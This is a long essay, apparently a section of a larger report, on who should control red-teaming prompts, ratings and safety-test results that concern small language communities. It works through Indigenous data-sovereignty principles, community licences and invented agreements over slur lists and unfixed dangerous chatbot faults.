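| Summary only | Contributors, if the published groups are large enough | Speakers, if attackers use the failure rates | The chance to recheck labels and reuse prompts |
| Delay until fixed | People whom an attacker could harm in the meantime | Contributors and the community, once the data is out | Early warning for other developers |
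| No release | Contributors and the community, from the public | Speakers, if the developer ignores the faults | Independent checks and reuse |

Delaying publication helps against attacks on the model but does not protect a contributor whom neighbours can recognise. Identification may even become easier with time. Li notes that more of the interviewed scientists could become identifiable as they publish more papers and as AI tools improve. A project should therefore consider what a reader could work out in five years as well as today.

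Lermen and colleagues write that earlier research on databases of facts about individuals found no generally effective protection except not releasing them. They think ordinary text deserves similar reconsideration. This is a strong argument for keeping a tiny community's prompts secret, but secrecy can also harm contributors. If four developers each need their own test and none of them shares, the same five speakers may have to write and read abuse four times. TukaBench's translation work took 70 to 100 hours per language, so at that rate four tests would take 280 to 400 hours, compared with at most 100 for one shared test. If nothing is published, outsiders would also have to take the developer's word that its model is safe in the language.

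Gated access can avoid much of this repetition, but how well it works depends on whom the reviewers approve. They may approve a well-known university more readily than a local teacher with no institutional email address, even though the teacher may be the person best able to spot a bad label. The project could reserve some places for speakers and pay someone to help them apply. It should also give each approved reader a slightly different copy so it can trace leaks.

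A project can set different access rules for different parts of its data. Rastogi and colleagues publish the PLACES prompts and annotations but review each request for the images, which makes sense because an offensive picture can spread on social media without any explanation. But the review only delays people who want such images, since some of the image models in the study are free to download and anyone can enter the published prompts into them. Publishing the prompts and restricting the outputs would work better for a chatbot test in which the answer is dangerous, such as instructions for a crime, and the prompt is harmless without it.

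For a language with millions of speakers, a project can usually reasonably release most prompts openly once developers have had time to respond, if it removes personal stories and contributors' details. For the community of 4,000, a public summary should state how many prompts the project tested, what kinds of advice the model got wrong and whether the developer fixed the errors. Approved developers could use the ordinary prompts about health and money under an agreement not to pass them on. The slur list should go only to people building a filter, and the story about the widow's goats should stay out of every release.

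## How communities govern language data

In the red-teaming projects described above, the organisers generally decided what happened to the data. For other kinds of data, such as recordings and health statistics, some Indigenous peoples have claimed the right to decide this themselves. This claim, that a people has the right to govern data from or about it, is called Indigenous data sovereignty. Ordinary privacy law does little to support it because it protects individuals rather than groups. New Zealand's Privacy Act, for example, doesn't recognise collective privacy, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024).

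### The main statements and their legal force

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998, according to FNIGC (2022), the First Nations centre that has looked after them since 2010. In FNIGC's *Understanding OCAP®*, ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, in the way a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, including planning and review. Access means that First Nations can see data about themselves wherever it is, and can decide who else sees it. Possession means physically holding the data, and is the most practical of the four because a council with the only copy can stop others from using it without going to court.

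The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* lists them as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. A developer could provide a collective benefit by making its chatbot safer for the speakers, even if it kept every prompt on its own servers. Under OCAP, it would also need the First Nation's agreement about who holds the prompts.

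Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, has its own principles, which cover authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* applies them to any digital information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. This definition is broad enough that it would include a harmful prompt in Māori and a chatbot's failure rate in Māori, even if the developer calculated that rate.

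Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets out Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and intellectual property, but it doesn't mention data.

| Statement | Kind of rule | When a developer has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | International declaration, not a binding treaty | When national law puts it into effect |
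| OCAP | Principles that First Nations have adopted | When a First Nation's law or a contract requires it |
| Māori principles | Principles from an advocacy network | When a contract, funder or employer requires them |
| CARE | Voluntary principles | When a contract, funder or employer requires them |

The Declaration supports Indigenous rights but gives no one a direct way to enforce them, as TKRI (2024), a Māori research institute, points out. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to bring its own laws into line with the Declaration, but it doesn't set rules for how a company in California handles a list of prompts. Each First Nation can give OCAP more force through its own laws and policies, according to ARMA Magazine's *Respecting First Nations Data Sovereignty in Records and Information Management*. OCAP is also a registered trademark, so FNIGC can act against a company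 that misuses the name, but not against one that ignores the principles.

New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure, but the country has a government policy on Māori data sovereignty rather than a law. Government guidance for businesses, on data.govt.nz, advises them to consider how Māori will benefit from the use of their data. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for any national approach to treat Māori data sovereignty as foundational.

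Most recent activity has also produced advice rather than law. The UN made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. Tribal leaders in New Zealand have drawn up safeguards for AI that uses Māori data, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*. The engineering body IEEE has a recommended practice for recording where Indigenous peoples' data came from, which the University of Waikato's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* lists among its key readings. None of these binds a developer by itself. In the United States, the Cherokee Nation has set up an AI task force, which could matter more in the long run because the Nation's government can pass laws and sign contracts.

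### Keeping both the data and the model

Te Hiku Media, a broadcasting and technology charity in the far north of New Zealand, keeps possession of its own archive of about 1,000 hours of Māori speech, recorded over more than 30 years. The charity belongs to five tribes, according to a media release from RNZ (2024), the national radio service. In 2024 it launched a tool that transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, as The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reported.

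Outsiders can use Te Hiku's tools without receiving the model behind them. A customer's program sends Te Hiku a recording and gets back a transcript. Kukutai writes that customers must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build their own collection of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* is named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship, and covers both the data and the models Te Hiku makes from it.

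Te Hiku Media can enforce its terms because it runs the transcription model. If customers break the terms, Te Hiku can end their access, leaving them with only the transcripts they have already made. A rival could still train its own model on those transcripts, so the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* forbids using the transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models. A company that did so secretly would be hard to catch.

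Individual contributors have less control over shared recordings than Te Hiku does. Its pronunciation app, Rongo, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. Once a user shares a recording, Te Hiku becomes its guardian and may train its models on the recording, as long as the use fits Māori values and supports the language. The contributor doesn't approve each use. This seems fair for a pronunciation exercise, but a contributor who had written a prompt about their own family would probably want more say.

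Te Hiku can't stop companies from finding Māori speech elsewhere. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser that handles Māori, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Te Hiku does hold both the archive and the model, whereas a community that red-teams a commercial chatbot has to send its prompts to someone else's servers.

### Licences that charge some users

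Most communities can't build their own models, so they have to let others use their data. Standard open licences give everyone the same terms, which favours whoever has the most computers and engineers. Okorie and Omino (2025) illustrate this with an invented case in which African researchers build datasets for 20 languages and their funder gives up all rights to them. A large technology company then uses the data for a translation tool that the contributors' schools can't afford.

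Okorie and Omino's solution is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License. People in developing countries may use and adapt the data if they share any new version on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before they start, such as money, computing power or a place in the project for the people who made the data.

The first real use of the noodl licence was for a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with 5 million speakers. People who had helped to make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The dataset was still the only one using the licence in April 2026, according to Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*.

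A company that breaks the terms may not lose much. Its rights end automatically, but it regains them if it corrects the breach within 30 days, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by the Kenyan law centre CIPIT. A company could therefore use the data and offer the benefit only if someone noticed the breach. Okorie and Omino accept that the owners of openly available data may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for AI developers.

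Accounts of the licence also disagree on whether local businesses may use the data commercially. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may do so only outside those countries. If so, a Kenyan start-up couldn't sell a Dholuo app to Dholuo speakers in Kenya. But Tarkowski, who examined the legal text, finds no general restriction on commercial use. A community should get a written answer before it adopts the licence. Tarkowski also notes that the extra duties don't apply to companies in China, because the licence relies on the World Bank's list of high-income countries, which doesn't include China.

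*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) presents a licence that is clearer about commercial use. The first dataset it covers is ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight paid speakers. Anyone may use the data for non-commercial purposes, including research. Companies need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The proceeds must pay for more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

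Rajab and colleagues project that reinvesting the fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year and support four full-time transcribers. Their stated assumptions don't lead to that result. They start with monthly revenue equal to 1% of the cost of the original dataset and increase it by 20% each quarter. If the cost of an hour of speech stays the same, 1% of the original cost pays for 0.1 hours, so the first year would add only

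$$3 \times 0.1 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3) \approx 1.6 \text{ hours}$$

The fees may still be worth collecting, but a community shouldn't count on the jobs.

Both licences require anyone who adapts the data and shares the result to use the same terms, but neither makes clear whether this covers a trained model. That depends on whether the model counts as an adaptation under copyright law, which is unsettled. A payment due before use avoids the question, because the community benefits before training begins.

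### Owning data that anyone can use

In Google's WAXAL project, ownership gives communities much less control. African universities and other organisations collected speech in 27 languages, with money and guidance from Google. These partners "retained full ownership" of the data (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *WAXAL*), but they also shared a commitment to open release (Siyavora and Diack, 2026, *WAXAL*, a Google blog post). The data is available under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and sell it if they credit the source.

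The owners can't revoke that licence for people who follow it. They can't turn away a company they distrust, charge it a fee or recall copies already downloaded. TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages* reported more than 4,000 downloads within days of release. The data belongs to the partner organisations, not to the 5,021 people who recorded the transcribed speech.

Ownership still has some value because the partners can use and license the data without asking Google. Open release also helps local companies, since developers can build products on the data without depending on Google's services, as Diack told TechCabal. The arrangement may well have been a good one for ordinary speech in languages with many speakers, but if the data had been a list of local insults, the partners would have given up the control they most needed.

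*WaxalNet* (2026) released most of its speech recognisers, which were trained on WAXAL, under the same open licence as that dataset, CC BY 4.0. Those based on Meta's MMS model are for non-commercial use only, because Meta had set that condition on MMS. The owners of the African speech had set no restriction that could carry over to the new models. *WaxalNet* also published guidelines against surveillance and cloning people's voices without consent, but CC BY 4.0 contains no such ban.

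### Review boards, gates and labels

A community can also control who does research. The Navajo Nation, in the southwestern United States, has had its own Human Research Review Board since the 1990s. Researchers need the board's approval to study people on Navajo land, and they must submit their papers to it before publication. The board can also withdraw its approval. But American tribes have limited legal power over outsiders who are not on their land, so a developer that hired a Navajo speaker in Phoenix through a freelancing website might never contact the board.

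Gated access applies at a later stage, when people ask to use a dataset. Tarkowski gives the example of Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. It lets the people in charge of a dataset register access requests and monitor its use. They can block someone who breaks the rules but can't delete a copy that person has already downloaded.

Labels are weaker still. Kukutai notes that they aren't legally enforceable but help institutions that want to do the right thing. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have attached digital labels to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress to explain how others should treat the recordings. One way to keep such conditions from getting lost is to put them inside the file, as a New Zealand government lab does with Te Hiku's licence, according to digital.govt.nz.

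| Tool | Who decides | What a breach costs | Control after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's own storage and tools | Te Hiku, on behalf of five tribes | Access, and possibly damages under the signed agreement | Strong while Te Hiku runs the model |
| Nwulite Obodo licence | Whoever provides the dataset | The right to use it, unless the user makes amends in 30 days | Uncertain |
| Esethu licence | The organisations that made the dataset | Depends on the commercial agreement | Uncertain |
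| Navajo review board | The Navajo Nation | Approval for the research | Only if the approval covers models |
| Gated access | Whoever reviews the requests | Future access | None without a contract |
| WAXAL | The partners, until release | The right to use it, if the user gives no credit | None beyond credit |

Researchers have used some of these tools for safety data. PLACES relied on contracts with universities and restricts access to its images, but the research team rather than the communities in the images decides who gets them. None of the red-teaming projects described above reports using a community licence or giving a community body the final say over release. The main cases in the table concern speech or research in general, so anyone applying these tools to harmful prompts will have to adapt them.

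### Why harmful prompts need different terms

Article 31 easily covers a song or a ceremony, but most harmful prompts, such as a request for help stealing an elder's pension, are not heritage, even if a speaker wrote them in the community's language. Copyright is also little help because it usually belongs to the writer or their employer, may not protect a one-line prompt, and doesn't protect facts such as a failure rate. Without copyright or a similar right in the data, a public licence gives the community little to enforce. A signed contract is stronger because it binds the developer even without such a right, but it doesn't bind anyone else who gets a copy.

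The African licences also distinguish users by where they are based, to stop rich companies from taking value without giving back. But the most dangerous users of a slur list may live in the same country as the community. The Nwulite Obodo licence would let members of a hostile majority there use the list free of charge, while a foreign company that wanted to build a filter would have to offer something first.

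A language charity might reasonably want as many developers as possible to train on its recordings, but a community that has written 150 test prompts needs to keep them hidden from most developers.

Withdrawing red-teaming data also has different consequences from withdrawing recordings. If a community withdraws its recordings, the developer's next speech recogniser may make more mistakes, whereas withdrawing the corrected answer about the weevil powder may lead the next chatbot to tell people again that their beans are safe to eat. The community needs the right to withdraw its prompts and a way to keep the correction in place.

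### An agreement for one invented project

Suppose a developer wants to test its chatbot in a language whose 4,000 speakers have an elected council. Before the developer finalizes the list of harms to test, the council consults its members and agrees to prompts about health and money but not ceremonies or insults. Five speakers then give their own consent to do the work.

The council and the developer sign a contract and appoint two stewards to look after the data. The council chooses one and the contributors choose the other, so that the council can't control the prompts alone. The developer pays for the stewards' time and for a lawyer whom the council chooses. Without funding, the right people may be unable to do the job. *Enacting Kaitiakitanga* describes a research project on traditional Māori healing in which the organisation best placed to look after the data received no money for doing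 so. At five hours a month each, two stewards would need pay for 240 hours over two years.

A right to sue in California would be of little use to this council. The developer therefore deposits $20,000 with an independent lawyer before work begins, and both sides agree to use an arbitrator in the community's country. If the arbitrator finds a breach, the money goes to the community. The contract should base the sum on a realistic estimate of the damage a breach would cause, such as the cost of writing a new test, because courts in some countries won't enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

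During collection, the contributors write 400 prompts and store them on an encrypted computer that the stewards control. Kukutai describes a similar arrangement for Māori family histories. The company Āhau makes the software but keeps no copy of the families' records, which stay on their own devices or their kinship group's computer. In the red-teaming project, the stewards also keep the contributors' names in a separate file, and the council can't see who wrote what. Contributors can remove any of their prompts until the developer receives them.

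The stewards then divide the prompts at random. They give the developer 250 to fix its chatbot and withhold the other 150 as a test that the chatbot can't pass by memorising answers.

For the test, contributors send the 150 prompts to the chatbot from an account whose contents the developer has promised not to store or train on. Three speakers rate each answer, which takes 15 hours in total at two minutes a rating. Suppose 30 answers (20%) are unsafe. The council receives the results at the same time as the developer, so it can warn people about the bad advice before the developer fixes the chatbot. Kukutai reports that Māori tribes used data similarly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when access to vaccination rates helped them decide where to send outreach workers.

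The stewards can't easily check whether the developer keeps its promise not to store the prompts. They could put a few invented place names in the 150 prompts and later ask the chatbot about them. If a new version's answer includes a detail from the prompts, such as a clinic in an imaginary village, the developer has probably trained on them. The absence of such details is only weak evidence that the developer kept its promise, because models don't reproduce everything in their training data.

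To fix the chatbot, the developer trains it on the 250 prompts with corrected answers. The contract allows this for the chatbot and its later versions, but not for a filter that the developer sells to governments. Contributors then repeat the test, which takes another 15 hours. If 12 answers are now unsafe, the rate has fallen to 8%, with a margin of error of about four points. The contributors also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about medicine. After a few rounds, they should write new test prompts, because each round sends the old ones to the developer's servers again.

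The contract sets different release rules for the results and the prompts. The developer publishes the failure rates once it has fixed the chatbot, or after 90 days if it hasn't. The council can correct mistakes in the report but can't suppress the numbers, which speakers need to decide whether to trust the chatbot. Another developer may ask for the 250 prompts. The stewards have 30 days to answer, and any developer they approve has to sign the same contract and pay its own deposit. The 150 test prompts are not available to anyone.

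After two years, the developer deletes its copies of the prompts, including any held by contractors, and tells the stewards which versions of the chatbot it trained on them. Those versions stay as they are until the developer retires them. If the council ends the agreement early, the developer can't use the prompts in new training. Before it builds the next version, it has to pay speakers to write replacement examples that cover the same dangers without the details the community wanted back. The contributors decide whether to keep the community's own copy, and any of them can have their own prompts deleted from it.

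## Whether communities should have rights over safety data about them

The council in the invented agreement has its powers because the developer signed a contract. Another developer could test its chatbot in the same language without asking anyone, by translating prompts with software and hiring one speaker who lives abroad. If communities should have a say over that developer's data too, they need rights that don't depend on its goodwill, whether from law, funders' rules or accepted standards of research.

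### Five kinds of data and six kinds of right

A community member who writes a prompt has the first claim to it. The community also has a claim if the prompt draws on something its members share, such as a custom. It has hardly any claim to a prompt that could have come from anywhere, such as a request for help stealing a pension.

A rating is one person's judgement of a company's product, so a community council seems to have little claim to control it. The community gains an interest when a project combines ratings and presents the result as what speakers think. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that a single label can hide whose values it reflects. A community can fairly ask a project to report such disagreement.

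Speakers have a strong claim to be consulted on how harm is defined, because a company may apply the definition to everything they type. However, they rarely have a say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three African projects in multilingual safety testing and found that only one had introduced risks defined in Africa. Kenya contributed tasks on fraud and phishing to a test of AI agents, but people elsewhere decided the harm categories, the scoring and the analysis.

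Test results describe the product being tested. For example, a finding that a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 20% of health questions in a language is about the chatbot, although it matters most to the people who speak that language.

Outsiders also make data without the community's help, for example by copying insults from websites. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *Statement by Grupo Intercultural Almaciga* (2025) told the UN Human Rights Council that non-Indigenous bodies had long collected data on Indigenous peoples in harmful ways and used it to make decisions about them. Such complaints are easier to act on when outsiders have copied existing material. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), the Algonquian Dictionaries Project demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. A community can't claim improper extraction when a stranger wrote the prompts from scratch, even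 if they are insulting or dangerous.

The possible rights differ in how much they burden other people. Telling a community about data requires little more from a developer than a translation. Consulting it takes weeks, and sharing benefits takes money. A right to delay release keeps findings from others for a while, and a right to forbid use can do so permanently. A right to stop a product's launch affects everyone who would have used the product, most of whom have no connection with the community. The more a right restricts outsiders, the more serious and specific the harm it prevents should be.

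In practice the right to be told comes first, because people can't exercise the other five over data they don't know exists. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) reports that few policies uphold Māori rights to the research data that universities collect about them, and treats being able to find the data as one of three things those rights depend on. Red-teaming projects that work through universities could easily leave prompts on a departmental computer without anyone in the community knowing.

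### The call for power to halt launches

An Indigenous youth advocate made the most far-reaching demand in the Manila Bulletin's *Data sovereignty is youth sovereignty* (2025). The advocate, a member of One Young World's Indigenous Advisory Circle, wants companies to involve Indigenous youth in red-teaming and give them "the power to halt launches when risks outweigh benefits". The advocate argues that young people should lead because they will live with the consequences longest.

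The column leaves open which launches these are. The power could cover a whole chatbot, or only a version that a company advertises in a community's language. For a whole chatbot it would be unworkable. Suppose 500 communities each had a 1% chance of objecting to a new model, independently of one another. The chance that at least one would stop it is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

The advocate also writes that Indigenous youth "are not asking for a pause on progress", which suggests a narrower power, such as one over products in the community's own language. That power would mostly affect the language's speakers, but some of them might want the product, and somebody would have to decide whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

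### The case for community rights

Indigenous peoples may freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development under Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory body, connects self-determination with data and discusses prior consent and the effects of AI. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, an opinion piece published by the United Nations, Park (2026) asks who has "the power to say no". Park wants Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards and audit AI systems. Participants at a meeting that UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab convened in September 2026 also called for genuine decision-making power, according to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026).

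Self-determination is a good reason for a people to control what it gives to outsiders. It is a weaker reason for them to control a test that a company runs on its own chatbot, because the result also matters to other users. It also gives little support to the claims of a persecuted minority that doesn't count as Indigenous, though a published list of insults could hurt its members just as much.

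Safety data could harm people who never contributed to it, which is a reason to give any small community rights over data about it. But people at risk have a claim to protection, which is not always the same as control. For example, families who live beside a factory should know what it emits and be able to get the emissions stopped if they are poisonous, but they shouldn't get to decide whether anyone else may see the measurements.

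Communities also have historical reasons to distrust outsiders who collect data. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, argues that language technologists treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity and bypass the people who have authority over it. In one example, a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's dictionary or any contact with the speakers. Researchers often justify such collecting as a way to save languages. Bird had spent years on this work and includes it in the criticism. After 25 years, Bird saw little evidence that documenting languages had done much to save them.

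Red-teaming can also exploit communities. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative, and that when volunteers do the testing, any action on their findings depends on the companies' goodwill. The history of exploitation is a good reason to insist on enforceable terms instead of a developer's assurances. It doesn't settle who should control a model's failure rate, because nobody took that number from the community.

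*Must NLP be Extractive?* (Bird, 2024) describes a different way of working. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds language software.) In an Aboriginal settlement of about 50 people in northern Australia, eight residents recorded guided tours of the place in Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers. A senior elder approved the route. Bird kept the recordings for use only in the settlement, because there was no other way to be sure what people would do with them. That protected the residents well, but if a community restricted its red-teaming prompts in the same way, a developer couldn't use them to fix a chatbot.

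The tours are also some evidence that people take part more willingly when they trust the arrangement. Residents had often stayed away from Bird's earlier activities, but everyone was eager to give a tour. Local control may have helped, but so may the task, which needed no writing and let people show off what they knew. Distrust of AI companies is easier to document. In November 2026, Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, warned against handing data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with educators in Hawaiʻi on tools for checking AI, notes that many Indigenous researchers doubt that AI can respect cultural nuance, and that this doubt complicates such work. If three of a language's five available speakers refused to take part, the project could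 no longer get three ratings for each answer.

Speakers also know which details are dangerous. An engineer might see no harm in a prompt that names a spring, while any speaker would know that two families are fighting over it. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources with language models, recommends that dialect communities help decide release conditions and review harms. Local knowledge is a strong reason to consult people, but it doesn't by itself justify a veto. Requiring developers to give written reasons for overriding a warning makes good warnings harder to ignore.

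### The case against, and the best replies

Test results can protect people far outside the community. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, describe an AI eye-screening tool, trained only on data from Chinese clinics, that wrongly flagged many Aboriginal patients as having eye disease. Any clinic considering buying such a tool needs to know about these errors. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, call for openly available safety tests in more languages and for developers to report how well their models perform in each language. They note that many developers don't list the languages their models support. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends that regulators require figures for each language in the risk assessments that companies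 must already complete under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act.

The best reply is that regulators and buyers mostly need the numbers, and can inspect the prompts in confidence if they doubt a result. But one overall number would not be enough. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards in its tests tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but that the gap varied by type of harm. Protection against attempts to get around the safeguards was weakest, and protection of intellectual property was strongest. A summary by type of harm can show this without revealing the prompts. Other developers have a better claim to the prompts themselves, but a community can share those under a contract.

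A community body could also use a veto to hide abuse by its own members. One reply is that Indigenous control doesn't have to mean control by the leaders. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) describes how the Sovereign Bodies Institute, an Indigenous-led research group, holds data on missing and murdered Indigenous people and grants access to advocates and investigators who apply and can show that they will handle it responsibly. This is good evidence that a community can control its data and still expose violence. It is less reassuring about a council whose own relatives are accused, because the institute wants investigators to succeed and such a council may not.

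These rights also raise the question of who can exercise them. Even Bird, who supports self-determination, writes that "No community speaks with a single voice" and warns that outsiders can unwittingly side with one clan or gatekeeper. Some rights need no representative. For example, a developer can announce its test results on local radio, so that everyone hears them at once and any speaker can reply. Where researchers propose to go ahead without the formal leaders' agreement, York University in Canada expects them to work through other community processes and document what they did, so that an ethics board can judge it. A right to delay or forbid does need someone to exercise it, so it is weaker where nobody can.

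Developers might respond to new duties by dropping small languages, because good community governance takes time. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) describes past data collection as largely extractive, but says fairer arrangements require building trust, which slows the work down. If the duties applied only to developers that test a language, a developer could escape them by not testing, while its chatbot went on answering in that language. Regulators could prevent this by applying the duties to any company whose chatbot answers in the language. The company would then have to tell speakers, in their language, either how the chatbot performed or that nobody had tested it.

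Bird would worry less about losing the companies' interest. Bird argues in the 2024 essay that people in small oral communities deal with the outside world in a second, more widely used language, and that technologies such as machine translation should target that language. Some communities might therefore lose little if developers left their own language alone, but they would need a way to stop chatbots from answering in it.

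Nobody owns facts about a product, but that doesn't rule out community rights over safety data, because societies restrict the spread of some facts without treating them as property. A doctor can't publish a patient's diagnosis, and a court may conceal a witness's name. Both rules protect particular people from a particular harm. A failure rate rarely identifies anyone, so a community that wants to keep one secret should have to explain what harm publishing it would do.

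### A slur list that the council wants deleted

Suppose 400 of a language's 4,000 speakers belong to families descended from refugees, and some of their neighbours still look down on them. A woman from one of these families notices that a chatbot uses the old insults for them, and she gives the developer a list of 30 such words. The community's elected council, which has no member from these families, says the list shames the whole community and tells the developer to delete it.

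If the council had a right to forbid use of the data, the chatbot would go on insulting a tenth of the community. A vote among all the speakers wouldn't help, because the insulted families would lose it. Lucas and colleagues propose a universal minimum for harms such as weapons instructions, with local harms left to the communities affected. They count caste slurs among the local harms, so their proposal works here only if "the community affected" means the people the slurs insult rather than the council, through which the majority could decide that its own insults are harmless.

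Canada's research ethics policy deals with this problem better than most statements about data sovereignty. According to JIBC's *Research with First Nations, Inuit & Métis Peoples of Canada*, researchers should consider people who have no voice in the formal leadership, some of whom may need special measures to keep them safe. A separate article allows research that critically examines Indigenous governments and people in authority, even without the usual engagement with community leaders. The policy covers academic research, not a company's tests of its own chatbot, but a developer could adopt the same rule.

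The council could do just as much damage by approving open release, because teenagers in the next village could then read the list aloud to the families' children. The people the words target should therefore decide who receives the list, whether the council wants to withhold it or publish it.

Even the right to be told needs a limit here, because if the council saw the list before release, it could probably guess who wrote it. The developer should tell the council only what it tells everyone else, which is that the chatbot insulted some speakers because of their ancestry and that the developer has corrected the problem.

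The families may disagree with each other, since some will fear that any list eventually leaks. But the developer can stop its own chatbot from insulting people using only the woman's report, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to do so. It should consult the families before giving the words to another company, and leave out any word they think would do more harm on a list than in a chatbot.

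### A dangerous fault that the developer has not fixed

In a second invented case, contributors ask a chatbot 40 questions about children's doses of a common fever medicine, and 12 of the answers (30%) are dangerous. The developer and the council both receive the results. Ninety days later, the developer has fixed nothing. If speakers ask 200 such questions a month, they will have received about 180 dangerous answers by then.

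The developer has a reason to keep the results quiet. The council may have one too, for example if the developer has offered to pay for a school and might withdraw the offer. In that case, a community right to delay the results would protect the developer. The delay would also affect people the council doesn't represent, such as speakers who live across a border.

Neither side should be able to delay a warning. A warning such as "Don't use this chatbot for children's doses" doesn't help an attacker, and parents need to hear it on the first day, without waiting for the 90 days to end. The prompts can stay private, since the warning doesn't depend on them.

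The answer changes if the fault lets users get around the chatbot's safeguards. Publishing the details could then help criminals anywhere, and a delay protects people outside the community. But the developer and the community may both prefer never to publish, since few speakers want their language to become known as a loophole. Gillespie and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many problems companies have fixed after red-teaming found them. An outside body should therefore receive the details immediately and set a date for publication.

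*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that public bodies should be partners in red-teaming because they can draw testers from a whole country and serve the public interest. These bodies would be suitable recipients of fault reports from many communities, but a minority in conflict with its own government would do better to report to a regulator in the developer's country.

This case is also the best argument for giving communities some power to halt a product. Contributors have measured a specific danger that falls mainly on speakers of the language. The developer could remove it by having the chatbot refuse dosage questions and refer parents to a nurse or a printed chart, while the rest of the chatbot kept working in every language. Parents would lose the 70% of answers that were safe, but they have no way of telling which those are.

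The community should be able to demand a quick decision on such a block, but an independent body should decide after hearing from the developer and from speakers who rely on the chatbot. The block should end once the chatbot passes a new test. In the meantime, speakers should check that the block hasn't spread to ordinary health questions.

### The limited rights that survive both cases

| Kind of data | To be told | To be consulted | To share benefits | To delay release | To forbid use | To stop a launch |
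|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that members wrote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The writer, and anyone the prompt would expose | No |
| Ratings | Yes, as totals | On how to report disagreement | Yes | Briefly, to correct errors | Each rater, for their own | No |
| Harm definitions | Yes | Yes, before testing | Yes, for the work | Until those affected have commented | Only for private knowledge | No |
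| Test results | Yes, at once | On errors and wording | Through a safer product | Only details that help attackers | No | One dangerous feature in their language, if an independent body agrees |
| Data outsiders made | Yes | If it is sensitive | If it copies their material | If it would expose people | If it would expose people or copies private material | No |

The first two rights hold in nearly every case, as long as the developer doesn't reveal who wrote what. Huron's *An Introduction to Ethical Research Involving Indigenous Communities* (2024) advises researchers to inform communities of results before publication, especially when the results are sensitive. A few days' notice would usually be enough for a council to prepare an answer. If the results show an immediate danger, the public warning shouldn't wait for the council's answer.

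Neither case is a reason to refuse communities a share in the benefits. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)* lists reciprocity, an obligation to give something back, among the values that First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities share. The developer should set the payment before testing starts and pay it regardless of the results. Otherwise a council might agree to soften a bad result so that the developer will fund a school.

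The right to forbid use narrows the most when applied to safety data. A community can use it to protect writers, people whom the data would expose, and private knowledge, but not to block the use of the failure rate or of a repair that keeps speakers safe. Lucas and colleagues suggest tiered consent, under which a community could allow research on its data but prohibit commercial use. That suits prompts and recordings, but it would be self-defeating for a correction to a commercial chatbot, because the speakers are using the commercial product.

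Most of the youth advocate's proposals are worth adopting in some form. Indigenous youth can take part in red-teaming, and companies should sign binding agreements with the communities whose data they use. But the advocate wants those agreements to be with "recognized Indigenous entities", and the refugees' descendants in the first case don't have one. Instead of a power to halt a launch, there should be a power to demand a fast, independent ruling on a dangerous feature. Any speaker should be able to use it, including a 19-year-old whom the council ignores, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous whoever reports it.
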